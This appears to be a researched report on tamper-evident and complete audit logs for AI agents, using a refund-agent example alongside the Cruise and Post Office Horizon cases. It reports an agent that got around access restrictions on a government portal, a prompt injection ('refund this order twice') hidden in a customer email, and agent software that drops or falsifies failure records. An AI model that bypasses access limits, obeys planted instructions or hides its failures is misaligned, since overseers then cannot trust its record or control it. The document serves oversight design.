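If the intruder breaks in after record 40, the only key on the machine is *K*₄₁. Changing record 17 would require *K*₁₇, and nobody can practically run the hash backwards to recover it. The second computer still has *K*₁, so it can compute every later key and check every tag.

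But the intruder can write false records from number 41 onwards. They can also delete the newest records and make it look as if the machine had crashed, unless the second computer knows how many to expect. An administrator who was there from the start could have saved *K*₁ before the machine erased it, so forward security protects better against a break-in than against an insider.

*Write-once storage* prevents changes instead of revealing them. It once meant optical discs but is now usually a setting in a cloud service. In the compliance mode of Amazon's Object Lock, not even an account's root user can overwrite or delete a locked version of a file before its retention date. In the weaker governance mode, users with a special permission can do so.

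The lock protects each version of a file, but someone can still upload a newer version under the same name. A program that opens the file without specifying a version will get the newer one. The original is still stored, so the shop can recover it, but its gateway has to request that version.

### Which attacker each design resists

| Design | Resists | Does not resist |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text file | Nobody with write access | Any add-on that can write to it |
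| File marked append-only | Agents and add-ons with ordinary rights | An administrator who can remove the mark |
| Hash chain alone | Accidental damage; an editor who cannot rewrite later hashes | Whoever can rewrite the whole log |
| Forward-secure log | An intruder, for records made before the break-in | Anyone with the first key |
| Chain or tree with an outside checkpoint | The operator, for records before the checkpoint | A split view; an operator working with the checkpoint's holder |
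| Tree with several witnesses | An operator who shows different versions | Enough dishonest witnesses |
| Write-once storage | Administrators, until the retention date | The storage company; a newer version under the same name |

The shop can combine a signed report from the desk, a Merkle tree, a nightly checkpoint with the auditor and a locked backup, which together would cover most of the second column. None of them can verify that the desk told the truth or reveal a failure that never reached the log. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues that introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

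Most of these designs detect tampering without preventing it, and only when someone checks. If the auditor compares roots once a week, an agent promoted by an edited record could pay 70 refunds on its own before anyone notices. At a 10% error rate, about seven would be wrong, and at £40 each they would cost £280. Comparing roots before each promotion takes almost no effort and removes much of that delay.

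A root hash that no longer matches shows that something changed, but the shop can't recover the original entry from its hash, so it needs an intact copy to restore the record. If both copies are arranged as hash trees, the shop can find a single altered record among a million by comparing hashes down about 20 levels.

In 2021, one of DigiCert's certificate logs stopped matching the root it had signed because a single bit in one entry's hash was wrong, probably due to a hardware fault. DigiCert could not correct the bit because the corrected tree would not have matched the signature, so the log had to stop accepting certificates.

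The shop should therefore decide in advance what the gateway does after a failed check. The cautious option is to send every refund to the manager until someone has restored the log. A rival could then demote an honest agent by corrupting one entry, but the shop loses only the manager's time. A hospital or power company whose staff could no longer do the agent's work by hand might need a second copy of the log ready to use.

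### What official bodies ask of agent logs

These designs can provide more than is officially required. In February 2026 the NCCoE, the cybersecurity centre of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a discussion paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The centre asked industry how agents can log their actions and intentions in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner", but set no requirement. Comments closed on 2 April.

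By mid-November the centre had released a summary of the replies and was taking further comments on a rolling basis. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term) described the project as still only a possibility. NIST's *Back to the Future* says more guidance on agent identity will follow. It also says that when people lend agents their passwords, nobody can later tell whether the person or the agent acted, and a perfectly preserved log would not help.

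*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In September an IETF working group adopted the document and replaced it with a new draft, *AI Identity Management System*. Zhao reports that the new draft requires audit records to be tamper-evident. This is more realistic than requiring them to be tamper-proof, but it binds only those who choose to implement the draft, and the text may still change.

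Zhao also found a gap in the draft's list of minimum fields. The list requires records to include the action an agent requested, but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A shop could follow the list and log "refund paid" without the amount. No hash could settle a later dispute over whether the refund was £40 or £400, because the log never contained the figure.

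Two other drafts do not yet have a working group's backing. One, submitted to the IETF, proposes that independent parties keep the evidence of what an agent did, because operators can change the audit logs they control. The other, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Birkholz, 2026), proposes linking each action to the user's intent and to the permission that covered it.

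The European Union's AI Act is the only binding text of the three. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and other articles require companies to keep those logs for at least six months. After an amendment in July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A refund agent would probably fall outside both groups.

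Article 12 does not require any specific protection against editing, such as hash chains or outside checkpoints, and Zhao notes that it leaves open which records would settle a given claim. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Until they are final, a company could meet Article 12's recording duty with a log that its own administrator can rewrite.

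## Failures that were never recorded

The returns desk opens a third parcel, finds it empty and sends no report. The log still passes verification that night, and so does the auditor's checkpoint, because both cover only the entries that were stored.

An unrecorded failure is an omission, and Zhao proves that no check of the log alone can find one. For example, a log of 49 refunds could come from a month in which the agent made only those 49, or from one in which it also made a fiftieth that went wrong and left no entry. The entries, signatures and checkpoints are identical in both cases, so a test that reads only those must give the same answer. That answer is wrong in one of the cases unless it is "cannot tell".

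Reading logs carefully doesn't help much in finding omissions either. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a programming agent's software leave the model's reply out of 14 logs, then asked two AI models whether each log was accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged seven of the 14 as inaccurate, but also flagged five of 13 accurate logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged eight of the 14 and 11 of 14 accurate logs.

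### How a failure goes missing

Someone may withhold the record of a failure, or it may be lost because of how the software works. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that this fault, or a similar one, had affected 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The logs looked complete, and the researchers noticed the problem only because they kept a second log outside the agent's software.

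A system can also wrongly record a missing reply as a success. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel company whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no answer before the timeout. The payment may still be waiting at the payment provider, or it may have gone through and only the reply got lost, so neither "paid" nor "failed" is a safe entry. The shop would make this mistake if it marked every refund as correct after two weeks without a complaint. Three lost reports of empty parcels would then count as successes, giving the agent 48 of 50.

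Some outcomes are reported only after the decision they should have informed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this happened on 18 June, but nobody notified Services Australia, the agency concerned, until 10 September. A review of the agent's record during those 84 days would have missed the failure if it relied on the agency's reports.

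Delay does more damage when failures take longer to report than successes, even if every report is true and eventually arrives. Suppose the desk confirms a good return five days after payment but takes 12 days to investigate and report a bad one. A new agent makes ten refunds a day and gets nine right. From day 5 to day 11 the store receives only reports of successes, and on day 10 the agent reaches 50 out of 50 and is allowed to pay refunds unsupervised. It loses that right on day 14, when the third failure is reported, after paying about 40 refunds on its own.

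### What Cruise left out of its crash reports

Cruise, a self-driving car company majority-owned by General Motors, lost its driverless permits in California partly because of an omission. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

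Three regulators needed to know this. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes what the department saw. A ruling by the California Public Utilities Commission covers its dealings with Cruise, and a *Consent Order* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, covers that agency's.

| Regulator | What it first received | What was missing | When the full account came |
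|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Video at a meeting on 3 October | Everything after the car's first stop | 13 October, after another agency told the DMV and it asked for the footage |
| Public Utilities Commission | No full account from 3 to 18 October | The full video | 19 October, after a formal data request |
| NHTSA | Full video and a written report on 3 October | The report did not mention the dragging, nor did a second one on 11 October | Corrected report on 3 November |

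On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and driverless testing. The suspension took effect immediately and, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), had no set end date. The DMV's grounds were that the attempt to pull over suggested the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the attempt. That day Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively" shared the full video with all three regulators. In a sworn declaration filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), an official called this inaccurate because the Commission had received the video only after asking for it.

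The Commission fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days (Claims Journal, 2024). The federal penalties were larger. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also added missing details to its reports on four other crashes, all minor. In November, the company accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

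Cruise left information out of what it told the people who decided on its permits. Nobody had altered the footage, so a hash chain over Cruise's camera files would have verified. NHTSA had both the full video and the incomplete report from the first day, so anyone who compared them could have found the omission a month before Cruise corrected it.

A driverless permit works much like an agent's autonomy level. It defines what the cars may do without a person, and the authority that grants it can withdraw it at once. To get its permit back, Cruise had to show the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies. The consent order required something like an autonomy rule, because every 90 days Cruise had to tell NHTSA which benchmarks it would have to meet to maintain or expand its operations, and which results would make it cut back. Cruise also had to report its vehicles and miles by postal area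 so that NHTSA could compare the number of incidents with the amount of driving.

But officials used their own judgement to suspend the permits, and one severe crash was enough. Under the shop's rule, one failure takes two percentage points off the score, however bad it is. Officials who suspect a gap can also demand the missing footage, whereas in AWS's automated scoring an unrecorded failure doesn't change the score or prompt anyone to ask about it. Cruise's staff, not its cars, left out the dragging, and the company paid the penalty. An AI agent has no money of its own to lose, so any penalty for hiding its failures has to fall on the people who run it or report on it.

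### Opening the record before the action

A missing outcome is much easier to notice if the action itself has already been recorded. If the gateway numbers actions consecutively and the store has outcomes for 1 to 16 and 18 to 50, the outcome of action 17 is missing. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating harm by groups of agents, numbers every entry on each monitored channel and raises an alarm when the next entry reveals a gap.

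The gateway has to issue the numbers instead of the desk, because a clerk who numbered the desk's own reports could withhold report 17 and give its number to the next parcel. Numbering batches isn't enough. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that links each batch of events to the previous one, which reveals a missing batch but not an event left out of a batch.

A stricter method is to write an "outcome pending" entry before the money moves and close it when the desk reports the result. The first rule of Nandi and colleagues' payment service is that it must record a payment before giving that payment any authority to proceed. In an append-only log, closing an entry means adding a second one with the same number. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) links an agent's request, the decision on it and the resulting success or error in this way.

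Actions that never happened need closing as well. Otherwise, a refund that the manager refused would look the same as one whose report got lost. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) therefore has separate closing records for actions that ran, ran partly, are still waiting or never ran. It also measures how complete the record of an action is:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{expected entries that arrived}}{\text{all expected entries}}$$

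If the shop expects a gateway entry, a payment confirmation and a report from the desk, and the desk never reports, ρ is 2/3. The measure is reliable only if the list of expected entries is complete. Removing the desk's report from that list would raise ρ to 1, even though the shop still wouldn't know what was in the parcel.

### Matching 50 refunds against 47 records

Pending entries depend on the gateway. To check the gateway as well, the shop needs a record that neither the agent nor the gateway writes, such as the payment company's list.

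Suppose the list shows the agent's first 50 refunds, while the store holds 47 outcome records, 45 marked "correct" and two marked "incorrect". A program that divides successes by records gets 45/47, or 95.7%, and would promote the agent. The shop first matches the two lists by action number.

| What the match finds | Number |
|---|---|
| Payment with a "correct" record | 44 |
| Payment with an "incorrect" record | 2 |
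| Payment with no outcome record | 4 |
| "Correct" record with no payment | 1 |

Four refunds have no outcome, but the totals differ by only three because an extra record offsets one of the missing outcomes. The extra record belongs to a refund that the gateway let through but the bank then declined, so the shop removes the record from the count. The match therefore has to run in both directions.

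The shop then asks staff at the desk about the other four parcels. The desk's notebook lists three as bad. One report was lost on the way to the store, and the form crashed on the other two when the clerk attached a photo. The fourth parcel is still in the post. The corrected count is 44 correct, five incorrect and one pending, so the agent's success rate can be at most 90%.

Both lists must cover the same period, or refunds made around midnight will look like omissions. Nandi and colleagues found that having two programs check a payment at once could also create a false conflict, because an old reading could arrive after a newer one. They fixed this by letting only one program read and update at a time.

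Where the shop looks for the answer also matters. In Nandi and colleagues' tests, simulated agents that sent a request again or checked the service's stored status settled none of their eight unclear cases. Those that had the service check with the payment provider settled six, and the other two were still pending there.

Dai and colleagues tested the same kind of matching on programming agents. They logged all traffic between the agent's software and the model, then compared that log with the software's own log, using rules they had fixed in advance. In one set of runs, they found 29 of the 30 omissions they had introduced. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

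### Silence as unknown or as failure

Before anyone asks the desk, the shop knows of 44 successes (*s*) and four unknown outcomes (*u*) among 50 refunds (*n*). The true share of correct refunds lies somewhere in this range:

$$\frac{s}{n} = 88\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{s+u}{n} = 96\%$$

Leaving the four out gives 44/46, again 95.7%, which treats the unrecorded refunds as if they had gone as well as the others. For promotion, the shop should use the lower figure, which counts missing reports as failures. The vendor, who gains from promotion, then has a reason to chase missing reports. Staying silent no longer helps the agent, so a clerk who wants to help it has to sign a false report, which the shop can later trace to the desk.

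If missing reports counted as failures for demotion too, a good agent could be demoted after a broken form or a hostile clerk lost three reports. Demotion therefore needs more care. The shop could treat the missing outcomes as unknown and have the manager approve refunds until someone finds out what happened.

Either policy needs a deadline. Normally, none of the latest 50 refunds has a report yet, so counting them as failures would give every agent a score of zero. The shop could base promotions on the last 50 refunds that are at least 14 days old, which would also have prevented the early promotion on day 10. Failures should still count towards demotion as soon as they are reported. Otherwise, an agent that suddenly got worse could make 140 refunds before any of them affected its score.

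### When a company may claim that its log is complete

Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* lists what a company must specify before anyone can check such a claim: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our logs are complete" specifies none of these. The shop could instead claim that, within 14 days, its log store holds an outcome for every refund build 7 paid in May, and specify that the claim be checked against the payment company's list.

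An auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if even one refund that the agent certainly paid has no outcome after 14 days. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the payment list captured every refund and the auditor can match each one to an outcome. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. For example, if the manager sometimes pays refunds through the agent's account, an unmatched payment doesn't count against the claim until someone shows that the agent made it.

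Zhao adds three conditions for claims about agents:

- **Coverage.** The evidence must be able to reveal any action that the agent's own log left out. An independent record that every such action has to reach would do this.
- **Authorisation.** If the policy requires a person's approval, an independent record must show that the person approved the particular action, including details such as the amount and recipient.
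- **Completeness apart from integrity.** Besides checking that the entries are intact, someone must test whether any are missing.

Zhao proves that a claim can fail if these conditions aren't met, but doesn't prove that it holds whenever they are. The proofs assume that the independent writer is accurate and that the company may hide actions but never invents them. The paper uses constructed cases, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real deployment.

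### Where no second record exists

The payment company's list covers only refunds the company handled. If the agent can also issue store credit through another system, those refunds appear in neither list. Nandi and colleagues simulated such a bypass. The payments visible to their service were identical in two runs, although the provider had taken 200 cents in one and 300 in the other.

The list also omits customers whom the agent wrongly refused. The shop could find some of them by matching refusals against its tickets, but customers who give up without complaining leave no ticket.

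*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a second record from the services an agent uses, which sign a receipt for each call and publish it in encrypted form. An empty list of receipts could mean either that the agent did nothing or that it used only services that issue none. The log's operator could also return only 10 of 20 receipts, and all 10 would verify. No service had adopted the scheme when Figuera described it.

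A second record can also repeat the first one's error. Dai and colleagues built a case in which the agent's software changed a failed test into a passed one before the result reached the model, so their log of the model's traffic contained the same false result. They caught the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, but only because they had also recorded how each program on the machine ended.

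The shop can reduce what it misses by making the gateway the agent's only route to money. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running, which would make a bypass harder but not impossible. Sardianos and colleagues also propose that, before the agent starts work, the operator publish a signed list of the channels the operator monitors and those it knows it does not. An investigator could then tell whether a missing record was lost or the operator never planned to keep it.

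## Disowned and disputed outcomes, and what signatures settle

A vendor that cannot forge, edit or hide a record can still dispute it. Suppose the shop leaves disputed records out of the count until the disputes are settled. The refund agent has 45 correct refunds out of 50, and its vendor disputes three of the five failures. The score rises from 90% to 95.7% (45 of 47), and the agent may now pay refunds alone. Disputing the three records has the same effect on the score as deleting them, but the vendor doesn't have to alter the stored records.

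Disputes can also remove successes. An agent with 48 correct refunds out of 50 falls to 47, or 94%, if a customer's complaint cancels one.

### Honest and dishonest denials

A source may repudiate a report by denying, truthfully or not, that it made the report. An operator may also deny that its agent acted. A party that claims its key was stolen is denying everything signed with that key since the theft. A customer who reverses an earlier success usually complains that the result was bad or later turned bad, without denying anything they did themselves.

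| Dispute | Honest reason | Dishonest reason |
|---|---|---|
| The desk denies a report | The store's software filed another desk's report under its name | The clerk never opened the parcel and wants to avoid blame |
| The vendor denies a payment | Another agent used the same login | The failure keeps its agent below the threshold |
| A customer reverses a success | The £40 never reached their card | They want the money twice, or work for a rival vendor |
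| A party says its key was stolen | A thief had it | It regrets what it signed that week |

The complaint looks the same in either column, so the shop has to collect its evidence before any dispute begins and should not reward anyone merely for filing one.

Operators' denials can easily be honest, because many systems don't record which agent acted. OAuth, the usual way of letting a program act for a user, identifies the registered program but, as Sharif's draft points out, not the particular agent running inside it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *attribution gap* for calls that carry a valid credential but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. It cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

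### What a shared key cannot prove

If the returns desk protects its reports with a message authentication code, the code can't settle a dispute between the desk and the store, because they both hold the same key. Suppose the desk denies sending a report of an empty parcel. The store knows it didn't write the report, but an outside adjudicator doesn't.

A digital signature avoids this because the store can check one but not make one. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, works roughly as follows. The desk picks a secret number *x*, its private key, and publishes *X* = *g*ˣ, its public key. It uses a kind of arithmetic in which raising *g* to a power is easy but working back to the power is impractical. To sign a message *m*, the desk picks a fresh secret number *k* and computes

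$$R = g^k, \qquad c = H(R \,\|\, X \,\|\, m), \qquad s = k + cx$$

The signature is the pair *R* and *s*. Anyone can recompute *c* from the message and check that

$$g^s = R \cdot X^c$$

The two sides match because *g* to the power *k* + *cx* is *g*ᵏ times (*g*ˣ)ᶜ.

A toy version uses only the remainders after dividing by 23. Let *g* be 2 and *x* be 7, so *X* is 13. If *k* is 4, then *R* is 16. Suppose the hash gives *c* = 3. Then *s* is 4 + 21 = 25, which reduces to 3 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here. The check compares 2³, which is 8, with 16 × 13³, which also leaves a remainder of 8. With numbers this small, anyone could find *x* by trial. Real keys are numbers up to about 76 digits long.

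The signature shows that the desk signed only if two further conditions hold. First, the shop must have a record, made at enrolment, that *X* is the desk's public key. Otherwise the desk can deny that the key is its own. Second, nobody else must hold the private key *x*. If the shop's IT department creates every desk's private key and keeps a backup, an adjudicator again can't tell which of the two signed.

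### The signed record, field by field

A signature, like a message authentication code, protects only the fields that went into it. Each field below rules out a claim that a party could otherwise make later.

| Field the desk signs | Example | Claim it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Type of message | Refund outcome report, format 2 | "That was a stock note" |
| Recipient | The shop's live record store | "We sent that to the test system" |
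| Action number | 30418 | "We meant another refund" |
| Order and amount | 1182, £40.00 | "The refund we saw was for £400" |
| Observation | Parcel opened, empty | "We found the right goods" |
| Evidence | Hash of two photographs | "Those aren't our photographs" |
| Time observed | 19 May, 10:42 | "We looked a week later" |
| Clerk and key | Clerk 4, desk key 12 | "Another desk's key made that signature" |
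| Nonce | A number never used before | "That copy is a second report" |
| Latest checkpoint | The log's root from 18 May | "We wrote that in April" |

The table has no field for "incorrect", the agent's build or the version of the autonomy rule. The desk saw an empty parcel, which the autonomy rule classifies as "incorrect", and the store learns from the gateway which build made the payment. The store adds those fields and signs them itself, so each party is responsible only for what it knew.

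The store must also keep the exact data that the desk signed. If a later export changes "£40.00" to "40", the hash changes and a genuine signature fails the check.

Sharif distinguishes an *attestation*, a claim only as reliable as the party making it, from *evidence*, which people can check without trusting its producer. The desk's signed report is both evidence that the desk's key signed these fields and an attestation that the parcel was empty.

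### Receipts, clocks and stolen keys

The desk's signature is *proof of origin*. To counter a claim by the store that the report never arrived, the desk needs *proof of receipt*, which is the store's signature on a hash of the report and the time of arrival. With both, neither side can plausibly deny its part, although a receipt shows only that a machine accepted the report, not that anyone read it.

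A store that wants to suppress failures could read the report and then refuse to issue a receipt. If the two exchange messages directly, whoever has to send last can always withhold the last message. The desk can address this by sending any report without a receipt to the outside auditor by the end of the day, so that the auditor can confirm when the desk sent it.

The time in the report comes from the desk's own clock, which may be wrong or which someone may have set back. A *timestamp authority* is an independent service that signs a hash together with the current time *t*:

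$$\text{timestamp} = \text{Sign}_{\text{authority}}\big(H(m \,\|\, \sigma) \,\|\, t\big)$$

Here σ is the desk's signature on the report *m*. The authority receives only the report's hash. The authority's timestamp proves that the signed report existed by time *t*, but not how long it had existed. The checkpoint field gives the earliest possible time of signing, because nobody could have known the root of 18 May before the log produced it. The timestamp and checkpoint together place the signature between two times that the desk does not control.

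These limits matter most when somebody loses a key. Suppose the desk's manager discovers on 9 June that a laptop holding the key is missing, and last saw it on 3 June. The shop should record both dates. (The web's standard format for lists of revoked certificates has a separate field for each.) Reports with a trusted timestamp before 3 June remain valid, and the store rejects anything signed with the key after 9 June. At ten refunds a day, about 60 reports fall in between, more than the window of 50. Discarding them all would leave the agent with no current record, so it is better to mark them as provisional and check the parcels again. Without trusted timestamps, a thief could date a forged report to May, and every report ever signed with the key would be in doubt.

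A signing key can leak through its own signatures, without being stolen. If a program uses the same secret number *k* to sign two different messages, anyone who sees both signatures can subtract one equation from the other and solve for the private key *x*. Sony lost the signing key for its PlayStation 3 this way in 2010.

A vendor can also falsely claim that its agent's key was stolen to disown a bad week. The shop can remove most of the temptation by rechecking its records against the claimed date of the theft without deleting any of them. Once the evidence supports the theft, the shop can leave the disputed payments out of the agent's failures. But the manager approves every refund until the vendor has replaced the key, so a vendor that makes a false claim loses the autonomy it was trying to protect.

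### A key is not a person's intention

Surapani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of proof that people often expect from a signature. *Key-holder non-repudiation* proves that whoever held a private key produced the signature, and existing tools achieve it reliably. *Intent non-repudiation* would prove that a person understood and wanted the particular effect. Nobody knows how to provide that for AI agents, because a model's reasoning comes between the person's instruction and the action and leaves no cryptographic trace.

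For example, a manager signs the instruction "clear today's refunds". The agent reads a customer's email in which someone has planted the sentence "refund this order twice", and it obeys. Every signature is genuine, from the manager's instruction to the agent's payment request, but the manager never wanted the order refunded twice. Human Delegation Provenance, a protocol that Surapani and colleagues describe, records the person's authorisation at the start of a session and adds a signed entry each time one agent passes work to another. It would show every step that led to the double refund, but not whether the manager intended it. They conclude that more cryptography cannot solve this problem. They suggest asking a person to approve consequential actions one by one, or proving formally that an action must fall within the original instruction.

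The problem is smaller for the autonomy rule than for a court. A court must establish what the manager and the vendor each intended and agreed to in order to decide who should pay for the second refund. The agent can be scored without knowing this, because an agent that follows planted instructions shouldn't be paying refunds on its own, whoever was to blame.

People's signatures have the same limit. A clerk may press "sign all" at the end of a shift, leave a terminal unlocked, or see "empty" on the screen while the software signs "correct".

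### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office scandal shows how much harm an organisation can do by treating disputed records as proof. The Post Office held the subpostmasters who run many of its branches responsible for shortfalls in their accounts, which from around 2000 were kept in Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded it from the subpostmasters and prosecuted many of them. About 1,000 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, which reports the findings of the public inquiry. English courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

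In a case brought by 555 subpostmasters, the High Court ruled largely against the Post Office on 16 December 2019 in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)* (2019). The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) has since published the judgment. Mr Justice Fraser found a material risk of errors when Horizon took in, transferred or processed data. The Post Office had maintained that its controls made that risk extremely low, which he called "wholly complacent".

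Some of the errors were hard to notice because they were rare. In the judgment's technical appendix, available from University College London's security blog Bentham's Gaze (2021), the judge rejected as supposition the Post Office expert's argument that a software fault would affect all branches often, so someone would soon spot it. One bug stayed in the system for five years before anyone properly discovered it, although its effects appeared in most weeks. Others depended on an exact combination of events, such as how fast someone worked or the moment a connection failed. Such faults produce scattered shortfalls, each of which looks like one person's mistake.

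Fujitsu's staff could also insert, edit or delete branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. A Fujitsu witness agreed that an inserted transaction would look as if the subpostmaster had made it. According to the appendix, the subpostmaster had to accept ordinary corrections from the Post Office, but not these insertions.

Nobody could reconstruct what the staff had done with this access. Fujitsu kept no logs of its privileged users before 2009, and from then until July 2015 the logs showed only when someone logged on and off. The experts established that staff had used one especially powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, about once every working day, but not what for. Staff filed forms for some changes, but they wrote many of these afterwards, and the person who raised the form was often also the one meant to monitor the change.

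Subpostmasters had few ways to defend themselves. They could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60. Keystroke records existed only in audit data that the Post Office had to request from Fujitsu, which charged for it. The judgment in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's archive records that Horizon had no "dispute" button for registering a disagreement, and that its designers left it out deliberately. Fraser held that nobody could blame a subpostmaster for "accepting" a figure that the system gave them no way to refuse.

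Digital signatures would have solved part of this. If each branch had held its own private key, Fujitsu could not have inserted records under the branch's signature. But the branch's terminal would also have signed any false shortfall that a bug produced at the counter, which would have made the Post Office's false evidence more convincing.

### A procedure for disputes

Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace every consequential action an agent takes, confirm that it was within the agent's delegated authority, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably offer all three. For the refund agent, contesting a record could work like this.

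Anyone with a direct part in a refund (the customer, the desk, the manager or the vendor) may dispute its record within 14 days of the report. They sign a statement that gives the action number, the field they contest and their evidence. The store marks the record as *provisional* and leaves the original entry unchanged. An adjudicator the shop has named in advance then has another 14 days to decide. The adjudicator should not work for the vendor, the returns desk or the team that runs the store, and must be able to get evidence from all of them. The decision and its reasons go into the log as a new entry, and the shop runs the autonomy rule again if the result has changed.

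Here the vendor denies that build 7 of its agent paid order 1182:

| Entry | Date | Content | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4211 | 19 May | Order 1182: parcel empty. Build 7 paid | Desk (parcel), store (build) |
| 4330 | 23 May | Build 7 went live on 15 May, a day after the payment | Vendor |
| 4331 | 23 May | Entry 4211 is provisional until 6 June | Store |
| 4634 | 2 June | Installation records confirm it. The failure belongs to build 6 | Adjudicator |

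The vendor was right, and the failure wrongly counted against build 7 is removed from its record. The desk's signed report remains valid because the desk attested only to what was in the parcel. If the store had overwritten entry 4211, nobody could later check whether the change was justified.

A deadline needs a rule for what happens when it passes. Normally the original record should stand, but a party that holds the evidence and won't produce it should lose the dispute. Otherwise, the owner of the logs can win every case by waiting. For the same reason, everyone entitled to dispute a record needs access to the evidence for at least as long as the dispute can last.

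Some complaints will arrive long after a 14-day limit. Card schemes often give customers about 120 days to seek a *chargeback*, in which their bank takes a payment back from the shop. A customer who never received a refund may use a chargeback to recover the purchase price. By day 120 the agent has made another 1,200 refunds and newer results have replaced everything in its window 24 times, so changing the old success to a failure cannot affect its current score. The shop should still add the correction to the log, because the old success may have contributed to a promotion that the agent did not deserve.

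### The agent's level while a dispute is open

The shop also has to decide what the agent may do during those 14 days. It could *freeze* the level, so that the agent keeps the autonomy it had when the dispute began, or *lower* it and send refunds to the manager.

| | Freeze | Lower |
|---|---|---|
| Who can abuse it | The vendor of an agent about to be demoted | A rival or a hostile customer |
| How | Dispute each new failure | Dispute one success of an agent with 48 |
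| Cost over 14 days | About 14 wrong refunds, or £560, if 10% are wrong | The manager checks 140 refunds |

Freezing an agent's autonomy during a dispute lets a vendor delay a reduction for as long as it likes by disputing one failure after another. Lowering autonomy during a dispute lets an outsider take it away from an honest agent with a single complaint. For refunds, the second abuse does less harm, since the manager can do the work. Where a delay could hurt someone and no person is available to approve each action, freezing may be safer.

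The shop can avoid much of this choice by treating disputed failures and disputed successes differently. A disputed failure keeps counting as a failure until the adjudicator overturns it, so the vendor gains nothing just by filing a dispute. A disputed success does not count towards a promotion, and it can cause a demotion only if the complaint comes with independent evidence, such as the payment company's record that the £40 bounced.

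A determined rival can still block promotions under this rule. A refund stays in the window for about five days, so one complaint every five days would hold back an agent that always has exactly 48 successes. Holding back an agent with 50 out of 50 would take three complaints in that time. But a rival acting as a customer can dispute only its own refunds, so it must first make real purchases and returns. The shop can also stop accepting unsupported complaints from customers whose earlier complaints failed.

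A claim that somebody stole the desk's key calls every recent report into question at once, so the shop should lower the level immediately and keep it there until someone has rechecked the parcels.

### Renewing old signatures

Disputes can outlast the cryptography that protects the evidence. In 1999, researchers factored a 512-bit number, the size of many keys then used for RSA, a common signature scheme. By the Horizon judgment in 2019, a signature made with such a key in 1999 would have proved nothing by itself, because anyone could have calculated the private key and forged the signature.

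The remedy is to renew the evidence while the old scheme is still secure. The shop gets a new timestamp, made with a stronger scheme, over the record, its signature and its earlier timestamp. If someone breaks the old scheme ten years later, the new timestamp still shows that the signature existed when nobody could have forged it. A single timestamp on the root of a Merkle tree renews every record beneath it, but only while the tree's hash function is secure. If that function weakens, the shop must rehash all the records with a better one. The shop must also keep the old public keys and the list of revoked ones, and renew their timestamps in the same way.

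A large enough quantum computer could work back from *X* to *x*, which would break both Ed25519 and RSA. On 2 December 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the systems affected, so the shop cannot tell whether its signatures are among them. Separately, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, a newer signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 cryptographers found the attack falls far short of breaking the standard as people use it today.

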